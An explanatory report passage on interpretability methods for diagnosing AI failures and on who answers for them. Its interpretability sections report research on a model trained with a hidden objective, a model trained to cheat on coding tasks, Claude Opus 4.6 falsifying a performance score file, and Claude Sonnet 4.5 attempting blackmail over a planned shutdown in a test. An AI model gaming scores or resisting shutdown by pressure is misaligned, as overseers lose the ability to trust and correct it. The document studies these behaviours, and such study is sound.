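| 85 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 2.1 |
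| 92 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1.5 |
| 95 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 3.0 |

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They redrew the graph for this longer conversation and found the same features behind the answer. They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through the same kind of weight adjustments that produced the unreadable 0.0137 in the inspection network.

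For an investigator this is stronger evidence than the tests with planted hints, which showed only that the stated reasoning had left something out. Here the researchers had a rival account of the calculation and could test it. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed parts of it and recorded the new answers:

| Suppressed features | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| First number ends in 6 | 98 |
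| Second number ends in 9 | 91 |

The answer 98 fits well because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit is the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have led to 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. The broader prediction held up better. Suppressing the last-digit features disrupted that part of the calculation and left the estimate of size mostly intact, while suppressing the size features did the reverse.

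The feature for a 6 and a 9 was also active in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year, 1995. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, so the model was again adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Replacing the feature with the one for two 9s changed the year to 1998. A vendor that repaired such a feature after one customer complained about arithmetic might also change the dates in another customer's bibliography, and rerunning the failed sum would not reveal the change.

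### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they explain only a small part of what the model computed.

Some of the failures come from *attention*, the part of a language model that moves information from one place in the text to another. The graph records what information arrived but not why attention selected it. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that was active on option B. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, which is what most needs explaining. An agent that picks one line out of a long cleaning log probably depends on attention in the same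 way.

The transcoder also doesn't reproduce all of the original model's activations. The graph represents what is missing with *error nodes*, which influence the output but have no readable meaning. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software written in jumbled capitals and misspellings, it refused, but the graph couldn't show why because nearly all the nodes for the jumbled words were error nodes. Unusual inputs cause many failures, so an investigator is likely to meet this problem often.

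A graph normally includes only active features, but a failure can happen because a feature was inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. If the model invents a fact, the investigator needs to know why those features were inactive. She would have to suspect them first and add them to the graph herself.

The substitute is an imperfect match for the original. In tests on a small research model with 18 layers, the substitute built with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, a figure that doesn't apply to Haiku. The researchers excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For any single prompt, they add a correction that makes the substitute's output identical to the original's, but the substitute may still reach that output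 through a different computation. When they made the same changes inside both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but increasingly different in later layers.

Step 12 of the agent's run suits this method in one respect, because the mistake was a single token, "11" instead of "10". If an attribution graph showed features for "period begins at this time" on the row label, and suppressing them changed the start of the search to 10:00, the engineer would know that the model had misread the label. She could then check whether the same features were active on other tables. But the prompt at step 12 also contained the agent's instructions and all the documents it had retrieved, and graphs grow with the length of the prompt. Each graph covers only one token and can take an experienced researcher an hour or two to understand.

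### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can test these methods more strictly on a model in which they have planted a fault. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to believe that *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training, had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide this from users. Teams then audited the model to see whether they could discover this objective. Some could only question the model and read its answers, while others could also look inside it.

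Lindsey and colleagues examined a model with the same kind of objective. They found that features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when no bias was relevant. When they asked the model for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "chocolate". In the graph, the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary cooking features, which training had apparently connected directly to chocolate, contributed much more strongly. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so an investigator who followed only the strongest arrows would have missed a cause of the original answer.

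A newer method found the objective in a simpler way. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which turns the activations at some point in a run into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations would change the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

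$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is those in the last layer at the same or a later token. Multiplying activations by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the model's usual last step gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point, whether or not it writes them this time.

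*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary, describes a check that the words shown by the lens can affect the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

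Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model from the auditing experiment just as it began to respond. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words even when the prompt was a simple multiplication. Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective, or with an older lens that doesn't correct for differences between layers. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have to pick them out from ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". Adebayo and colleagues found the same weakness in explanations of image models.

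The words may also reflect what a model has read more than what it is doing. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks, first by having it read invented documents about cheating and then by rewarding it during practice. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared on ordinary programming requests after the reading alone, and the practice then made them stronger.

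### From planted faults to real ones

One case in the 2026 paper is close to a diagnosis of a real failure. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score. The model instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false figures and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit.

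The transcript already proved that the model had falsified the score. The lens adds evidence about whether this was a mistake, such as confusing the score file with a settings file, or a deliberate attempt to make false figures look plausible. The repair depends on which it was, since a clearer file name would prevent a mistake but not a deception. The evidence is only suggestive, because "realistic" could mean several things and the researchers did not report removing it to see whether the model would leave the file alone.

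They did run such a test in another case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, so the researchers suppressed those words and others like them. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in the other 93%, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test.

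This finding matters for the factory's plan to run 40 old deviations through its agent every week. If the model recognises the old cases as tests, it may handle them more carefully than new ones. The factory can reduce this risk by giving the old cases current dates and putting them in the normal queue.

An empty result from the lens is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The lens can directly identify only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. The patterns it detects make up less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues add that a model might carry out well-practised misconduct without any related words appearing in the lens output. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method, attribution graphs, would be quite likely to miss an important problem, so finding nothing should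 reduce suspicion only slightly.

### Do simpler methods work as well?

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting requests that would help someone do harm. Some requests came with *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The researchers fitted their detectors to 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections and with different jailbreaks.

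An ordinary probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector using the single best feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost useful information.

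The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similar disappointments. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), for example, found that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. It also points out that earlier successes each relied on a single detailed example, and that researchers had not always compared them with strong alternatives.

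These results are good evidence against using a sparse autoencoder as an alarm for a known problem. Investigating a failure is different because a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, and an engineer who doesn't know what went wrong has none. Lindsey and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that simple tools may be enough to test an explanation, but somebody has to think of the explanation first.

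Smith and colleagues partly agree. Their autoencoder quickly revealed that harmful and harmless examples in their data differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets. They removed this shortcut, which was like the yellow light in the tablet pictures, before making the comparison. They still think autoencoders are promising for exploring mysterious failures. But they think they could have found the formatting differences without one, given more time, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar results from using simple methods to find such flaws in data.

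The factory's technician sorted rejected pictures by time and machine and found the glare without any interpretability research. A firm should try that kind of comparison first, use a probe if it wants to watch for a fault it already knows about, and turn to autoencoders or graphs when it has run out of explanations to test.

### Who can look inside

The factory trained its inspection network itself, so its engineers can record every activation. They can't do this with the language model behind the agent, because the vendor keeps the weights private. They can only send it text and read its output, and even a skilled engineer can't recover the activations from that.

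Firms that run an open-weights model, one whose weights the developer has published, have more choice. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is a public tool for drawing attribution graphs and changing the features in them. Its developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers adjusted in training). According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have together repeated and extended the work on such graphs. Anthropic also released code for the J-lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. These efforts show that the methods work outside the company that invented them, but they don't let outsiders check what Anthropic reports about the inside of its own closed models.

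The factory's contract can require the vendor to investigate serious failures and keep the version of the weights that produced them. With those weights and the exact input, the vendor can recompute the activations months later, apart from small differences in rounding, but nobody can if the vendor has deleted the weights. Running the failed case on an open model is a weaker option, because it would show how a different model handles the hourly summary, even if both models made the same mistake.

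Suppose the vendor proves that its model took "11:00" to be the start of the hour. Several people could still have prevented the false report. The vendor could have trained the model to handle ambiguous labels. The engineer who designed the summary could have written "10:00 to 11:00". The manager could have chosen not to use the agent for diagnosis, and the engineer who approved the report could have checked the cleaning log. Nobody can tell from the model's activations which of them had a duty to prevent the false report.

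## Deciding who answers for a failure

Suppose the factory takes apart a coating drum that was working properly because of the false report, and loses three days' production from it. When managers ask who is responsible, they could mean who caused the loss, who is to blame for it, who must pay, or who must explain what happened and put it right. These can be different people.

The loss had three causes: the ambiguous label "11:00", the model's misreading of it, and the engineer's approval of the report. The drum would have kept running if any one of them had been absent. A person who helped cause the loss deserves blame only if they fell short of what others could fairly expect. The engineer may deserve some blame if he had time to open the cleaning log, but much less if he had forty reports to approve that morning. The factory bears the cost unless a contract or a court shifts it to somebody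 else, even if nobody did anything wrong. The duty to explain and repair belongs to whoever can change the label and search older reports for the same mistake, even if that person was away when the loss happened.

A firm that dismisses the engineer has dealt with blame, perhaps wrongly. The label still reads "11:00".

### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. His argument runs roughly like this:

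1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if they knew enough about how it would behave and had enough control over it.
2. The maker of a learning machine doesn't write the rules it ends up following, and those rules may change after the sale.
3. The user can't predict or control the rules either.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody with enough knowledge and control to blame.

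Matthias thought that society could avoid this *responsibility gap* only by giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

Part of the argument doesn't apply to the inspection network, because the factory froze the network's weights and it still behaves as it did when the engineers tested it. They still can't predict how it will classify a new tablet, and the argument depends on whether that counts as not knowing enough.

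Being unable to predict each of the network's ordinary misses doesn't excuse the factory. It doesn't know which ten defective tablets will get through tomorrow, but it knows that about ten will. If that rate is too high, the factory is to blame for carrying on. Likewise, a quarry owner who blasts next to a road isn't excused by not knowing which car a stone will hit.

The argument is much stronger when the failure is a surprise. Nobody at the factory knew that the network would reject rough tablets under a tilted lamp diffuser, and no reasonable test plan would have listed that combination. If the network had unexpectedly passed cracked tablets instead, a patient could have been harmed without anyone having known even how often the network made that error.

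### Choosing, approving and carrying on

The usual reply is that people still took actions they understood and controlled. They chose a neural network over a hand-written rule, approved the tests, connected the network's verdict to the air jet, and left the system running. A person can answer for any of these actions without being able to predict the network's individual scores.

The reply also covers some cases of ignorance. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed people who do harm unknowingly because they earlier failed to find something out, such as a doctor who hasn't kept up with the medical journals and gives a treatment that others know to be harmful. An engineer who never tested the network on blue tablets is in the same position when it passes defective ones, because he should have known about the problem.

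Philosophers disagree about how far the blame extends. Suppose two factories both fail to test their blue tablets, but only one factory's tablets injure a patient. Some philosophers think both engineers are equally to blame, for skipping the test. Others think the engineer at the unlucky factory is also to blame for the injury. The disagreement matters when deciding on a punishment, but makes little difference to the repair, since both factories need to test blue tablets.

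Under the reply, nobody is to blame if everybody chose, tested and approved with reasonable care and a patient was hurt anyway, and perhaps nobody needs to be. A well-tested medicine can harm a patient who has an allergy that nobody could have known about, and most people would call that bad luck. Matthias adds that many more accidents may count as bad luck with learning machines than with conventional ones, whose faults an engineer could in principle have found by reading the design.

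That worry shrinks once an unexpected failure has happened. Nobody was at fault for the 2,000 tablets wasted on the first morning with the tilted diffuser. But if the factory straightens the diffuser without adding a check for bright spots, and the problem recurs in March, the person who decided against the check bears some responsibility.

### Whether people choose inscrutable systems

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll goes further in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018). He argues that people can always understand a software system at some level, through its purpose and design or through its inputs, outputs and effects. Those who build and operate a system have to decide that it is fit for some use. When outsiders can't examine it, that usually reflects a choice by people with power over it. Kroll doesn't want policymakers to accept that some systems have to be inscrutable.

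The vendor of the tool that scores workers chose to keep the scoring method secret, and the factory chose to buy the tool on those terms, so neither can fairly use the opacity of the scores as an excuse.

The claim is true of the inspection network, but there it does less to settle who answers for a failure. The factory did choose an opaque model, which stops forty more defective tablets a day than the hand-written rule would. A deliberate, well-documented and correct choice can still leave people unable to explain what happened in a particular case.

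Suppose the factory has an excellent file on the network, containing the intended use, the test results and the plant director's signed acceptance of about ten missed tablets a day. Then a cracked tablet with a score of 0.31 reaches a patient. The file shows who accepted the risk and on what evidence, which is most of what anyone needs to judge the director. But it doesn't show why this tablet scored 0.31, so the quality manager has to decide whether to stop the line without knowing if the tablet was one of the expected ten or the first sign of a new fault.

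Kroll's argument is useful for identifying the people who must answer for a system, but less useful for helping them decide what to say about a single failure.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Compensation doesn't always satisfy people who have been harmed. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that they will also want somebody to punish, and that when nobody is a suitable target, they may choose someone anyway.

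According to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, the blame for an automated system's failure is likely to fall on the nearest operator, even if that person had little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and, by extension, its maker.

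One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom done because the automation normally did it. They pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Many accounts treated the crash as pilot error. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made errors, but she asks who designed a system that left them out of practice and then handed them the aircraft in an emergency.

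The fatal Uber crash in Tempe shows how hard it is to divide responsibility between an operator and a company. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, but criminal blame fell on the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment five years later, in 2023, and received three years' probation. In 2019 a prosecutor had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The operator was partly to blame because she had been looking away from the road. But the NTSB also criticised Uber's assessment of risks and its supervision of operators, and the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the autumn before the crash.

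In a moral crumple zone, an operator takes more blame than her control over the process justifies. Blame alone doesn't make a case a moral crumple zone, since operators can be careless. At the tablet factory, a manager might tell a patient's family that an operator "checks the network's work", but she checks only rejected tablets and never saw the one that hurt the patient.

### Horizon, where the fault was traceable

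In 1999, Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology firm Fujitsu, in its branches. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office made the *sub-postmaster*, the person running the branch, cover the difference. It prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting.

Horizon used written rules, and investigators could follow at least some of its errors from start to finish. In October 2015 a sub-postmistress serving Dalmellington, in Scotland, entered a cash delivery of £8,000. The screen didn't clear, so she pressed the key repeatedly, and Horizon recorded the same money four times. Her accounts now showed £24,000 that didn't exist. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 duplicated deliveries over five years, most of which staff had since corrected.

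A sub-postmaster in court had no such records. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. The Post Office also wrongly denied that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had known of faults and not disclosed them. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

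The BBC reports that more than 900 people were wrongly accused, while The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015.

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams found that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon was capable of errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. In the inquiry's own summary, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), he describes ordeals ranging from demands for small sums to wrongful imprisonment. The Independent reports that he found at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility"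 that 13 had taken their own lives.

The reply to Matthias is that people can be blamed for what they should have known. The employees who insisted that Horizon was accurate had, or could have obtained, the knowledge that blame requires. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, said much the same in his apology: "Lots of people made choices over two decades".

Public money has paid for most of the redress. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* puts the total at more than £1.2 billion for 9,100 people. How much each person should get has also been disputed. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025), Williams recommended defining "full and fair" redress as what a claimant would win in a civil court.

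The first volume of the Post Office Inquiry's final report deals with the human cost and redress, but the findings on blame are taking longer. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest of the report, and described even that as unlikely. The police were waiting for the rest before recommending charges.

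The system in this case was opaque because people withheld what they knew. A trained model would have made the denials easier to maintain, because the Post Office could have said, truthfully, that its engineers had looked and found no faulty line of code. A firm that accuses people based on a model's output should therefore give them the records for their own case, and shouldn't treat a failure to find a fault as proof that there was none.

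### An AI agent that never mentioned the rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a more direct attempt to blame a machine. In October 2025 its investigators inspected a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, and found that it was distributing drugs without *process validation*, evidence gathered beforehand that a process reliably produces what it should. US regulations require this evidence. The firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because, as FDA wrote to the firm in its warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the AI agent it used "never told you it was required".

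The firm had also used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA objected that nobody had properly reviewed the documents, not that AI had written them. It cited the regulation that makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. If the firm goes back to making drugs, an authorised person in that unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces or recommends. FDA addressed the letter to the owner and gave her 15 working days to respond.

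The excuse fails even on Matthias's terms. The owner did not know about a published regulation, but she could have looked it up or asked a consultant without knowing how the agent worked. FDA takes a similar position on contractors elsewhere in the letter, treating them as extensions of the manufacturer and holding the owner responsible for the quality of her drugs regardless of her agreements with them.

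FDA's remedy can miss omissions, though. A reviewer can spot a wrong temperature in an AI-written procedure, but she would notice that the agent had left out a procedure only if she already knew that the law required validation, or worked from a list of requirements that somebody had drawn up without the agent. For the same reason, the tablet factory's engineer should compare each draft deviation report with a fixed list of logs to consult.

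Purolea had other problems besides its use of AI, so it would also be wrong to say that AI brought the firm down. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit hadn't made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. By the time of the letter it had stopped production. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the letter as the fourth from FDA to mention AI.

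### Whom managers would hold responsible

Purolea's owner had a regulator to tell her who was responsible. Inside most firms the matter is less settled. The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a consequential mistake by an AI system, as part of its 2026 report *The Adaptive Advantage*. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* gives the results:

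| Who should answer | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| The employee using the AI agent | About a quarter |
| That employee's manager | About a quarter |
| The company's risk team | About a quarter |
| The AI vendor | Around 10% |
| Not sure | Around 10% |

Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper article drawing on Bloomberg's coverage, also reports that 48% of the managers let AI do work but require a person to approve it, 35% use it for drafts or suggestions, and 17% let it act on its own with some monitoring. Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the report, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders about responsibility, they most often say they hadn't thought about it.

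A survey by ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage computer systems, had different results. According to Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*, 28% chose the board or an executive, 20% didn't know, 18% chose the head of technology and only 2% chose the vendor. The two surveys probably used different wording and reached different people, so their results don't show that opinion changed.

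Neither set of results shows which of the four questions people thought they were answering. Two managers might agree about the facts, yet one might choose the employee because she typed the wrong instruction, and the other the risk team because it should have set limits on what the agent could do. There is still a danger that, after an accident, three departments will each expect another to investigate.

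Many of these accidents will have an obvious cause. Entrepreneur reports an example from Leeron Walter of Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees. At an unnamed electronics company, a marketing employee used AI to set and publish prices. A mistake in the instructions put a leading product on sale at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. The company had no rule requiring someone to approve a discount that large.

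Wharton Human-AI Research's *As AI Takes On More Work, Which Skills Matter Most?* reports that the organisations with the strongest returns from AI have established clear ownership, among other things. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may be better both at establishing ownership and at getting returns from AI.

### Injured customers and the new EU rules

An injured customer needs to know whom to claim from, even if the firm leaves blame undecided for years. In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive will continue to cover earlier ones. The new directive expressly covers software, which includes AI systems.

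Liability under the directive is *strict*. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. This closes much of Matthias's gap as far as compensation is concerned, because a maker can owe it without being to blame.

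Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, or loss of data that isn't used for work. The factory couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of a ruined batch. A worker who lost pay because of a bad score couldn't use it either, since financial loss alone doesn't count.

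Proving a defect in an opaque system could be impossible, so the directive changes who has to prove what. In an invented example, a trained model controls a robot arm that stacks cartons. The arm swings round and breaks a packer's wrist, and she sues the arm's maker.

She first presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her medical record and a colleague's account. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with trade secrets protected. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is 4 million weights. If the maker refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the arm was defective.

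If the maker hands over everything and the logs show the command to swing, but nobody can say why the model issued it, the packer can rely on another presumption. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical or scientific complexity, and she has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She might show likelihood with the maker's own tests, if the arm nearly always stopped in those tests when a person came within a metre.

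(A court will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.)

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It could produce a video showing that she broke her wrist in a fall before the arm moved, or evidence that the arm had behaved as safely as anyone was entitled to expect. It can't rebut them by saying that its own engineers can't explain the swing. It may have a separate defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states have some freedom to withdraw that defence.

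When nobody can explain the failure, the maker bears the loss if the injured person can show that a defect is likely. This is nearly the reverse of the English presumption used to convict sub-postmasters, which required the party without the records to show that the computer was wrong.

Patients who take the tablet factory's products are in a different position, because the product they claim for is the tablet. Someone who swallowed a cracked slow-release tablet doesn't have to show anything about the network that approved it. But she will find it hard to prove that the tablet was cracked, because she has swallowed it.

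The factory will point to its low error rate. Ten of the 500 daily defects are cracked coatings. If the network misses 2% of those, it passes one every five days, or about one in 490,000 of all the tablets it passes. But she has already suffered an overdose, so the useful comparison is with other ways of getting one. Suppose a cracked tablet always causes an overdose like hers, and other causes, such as taking two tablets by mistake, do so once per million tablets:

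$$P(\text{cracked} \mid \text{overdose}) = \frac{1/490{,}000}{1/490{,}000 + 1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.67$$

A cracked tablet is then the more likely explanation, despite the tiny error rate. If the other causes produce an overdose once per 100,000 tablets, the probability that a cracked tablet was to blame drops to about 17%. The factory could best rebut the claim with evidence about those other causes or about her batch, such as the stored pictures of every tablet in it.

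### Dividing the duties in the tablet factory

Courts and regulators mostly decide who answers for a failure after somebody has suffered harm. The factory can do more beforehand by deciding who has which duty. When drafting these duties, it can apply Matthias's premises by giving nobody a duty without the knowledge and control to carry it out. If it finds a gap in the draft, it can still close it before anyone is harmed.

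In ITPro, Donna Wilczek of Basware says that accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". Daria Hvizdalova of Make wants every important AI workflow to have a named owner with the authority to change or suspend it. Both work for companies that sell business software, but the advice is sound and is a direct remedy for moral crumple zones.

For the factory, the division might look like this. The supplier is the vendor of the language model behind the agent, since the factory trained the inspection network itself.

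| Party | Duties before a failure | Duties after a failure | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Announce changes to the model; state known limits | Investigate; keep the version that failed | The exact input from the factory's log |
| Factory, through its plant director | Decide what each model may do; accept the error rate in writing | Compensate patients; pay for the repair | Honest test results, including the bad ones |
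| Quality manager | Approve tests; watch for drift; stop the line if limits fail | Find the cause; publish an account inside the firm; check past cases | Power to stop the line without asking |
| Operator | Judge the rejected tablets in her tray; report anything odd | Say what she saw | Time, a good lamp and no penalty for reporting |

The engineer who approves the agent's reports has duties like the operator's. He is responsible for comparing each draft with the logs on his list, as long as his queue leaves him time.

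The contract with the supplier is worth checking closely, because a supplier can have a duty to investigate a failure without having a duty to pay for it. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, €60,000, and a false report leads to a recall that costs €2 million, the factory bears 97% of the loss even when the supplier is entirely at fault. The factory can negotiate a higher cap, buy insurance or keep the agent away from decisions that could lead to a recall. Under the directive, it can't use the contract to reduce what it owes an injured patient.

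This example applies the division to a week when the network fails its check. On Monday the quality manager feeds in the 50 known defective tablets, and the network misses six, which is above the alarm limit of four. She stops the line, as she is entitled to, and tells the plant director that the miss rate may have risen to about 10%. He has a large order to ship, so he overrules her and restarts the line for two days while she looks for the cause. If she is right about the rate, about 100 defective tablets will leave the factory in those two days, compared with 20 in normal running.

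On Wednesday she finds that a new cleaning fluid has left a film on the camera lens, which caused the misses. Nobody is to blame for the misses before Monday if the purchasing department assessed the fluid properly, as the factory's change control requires. The director is to blame for the 80 or so extra tablets after Monday, because he knew the probable rate and could have kept the line stopped. The factory pays for the recall and any injuries. The quality manager must explain the failure and work out from the stored pictures when the film began to form and which earlier batches it affected.

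The bad test result was unlikely to be chance, though the director's best defence would be that it might have been. At the normal miss rate of 2%, a set of 50 gives six or more misses only about once in 2,100 days. He could also have had her run the set again before lunch to check.

The operator at the reject tray did nothing wrong all week. She may have noticed on Friday that fewer tablets than usual were arriving in her tray. If she told a supervisor who took no action, the supervisor also has to explain why.

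## Explaining a decision to the people it affects

A worker who loses pay over a bad score can't claim under the EU's product liability rules, and she probably wants an answer before she wants a lawyer. Suppose the tablet factory's scoring tool gives a packer 61 points out of 100 for the month. The factory's limit is 65, so she loses a €150 bonus and gets a written warning. She asks her manager why, and he tells her that the system gave her 61, which she already knew. She could have been asking for any of five things:

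| What she may need | Example | Can the employer supply it if the model is opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| The facts used about her | Two late arrivals this month | Yes, from the stored input |
| The rule, or at least the main factors | How many points a late arrival costs | Not the rule, and only estimates of the factors |
| What would have changed the result | Her score with no late arrivals | Yes, by replay |
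| Why such a rule is justified | Why a stopped machine should count against a packer | Partly |
| A person able to reverse the decision | A manager who can restore the bonus | Yes |

The model's scoring rule is the only part of the explanation that opacity rules out completely. The vendor could estimate the main factors with feature attributions, though these can mislead even when calculated correctly. The factory can also explain why it scores packers at all, why it chose those records and how it tested the scores. The fourth answer is "partly" because the factory can't justify a pattern in the model that nobody has found.

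So a manager's excuse that the AI is too complex to explain covers only one item and part of another. *Inside the Black Box* (Arora and Calegari, 2026) warns that companies may use this excuse when an algorithm decides who gets a shift or a bonus, or who is first in line for redundancy. In the packer's case the excuse may be false, because the vendor's secret method could be a short table of points.

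The facts behind a decision are the easiest thing to give a worker, and sometimes all she needs. If she learns that the tool counted her as late on two mornings when the badge reader was broken, she can point that out without knowing anything about the model.

### What would have changed her score

A *counterfactual explanation* tells a person what change in the input would have led to a different output. The vendor can find one by replaying the packer's record with something altered, without reading the model's weights. Many alterations would get her to 65, so the software usually searches for the smallest:

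$$\min_{x'} \sum_j \frac{|x'_j - x_j|}{s_j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \geq 65$$

Here $x$ is her record, $x'$ is the altered record, and $f$ is the model's score. $s_j$ is how much item $j$ typically varies between workers. Dividing by $s_j$ lets the software compare a change in minutes with a change in months.

Suppose the tool uses four items, and the vendor changes them one at a time:

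| Item | Her record | Value that gives 65 | Typical variation | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months of service | 14 | 26 | 24 | 0.5 |
| Minutes her machine was stopped | 90 | 60 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Cartons packed per hour | 52 | 58 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Late arrivals | 2 | None (0 gives 63) | 1 | – |

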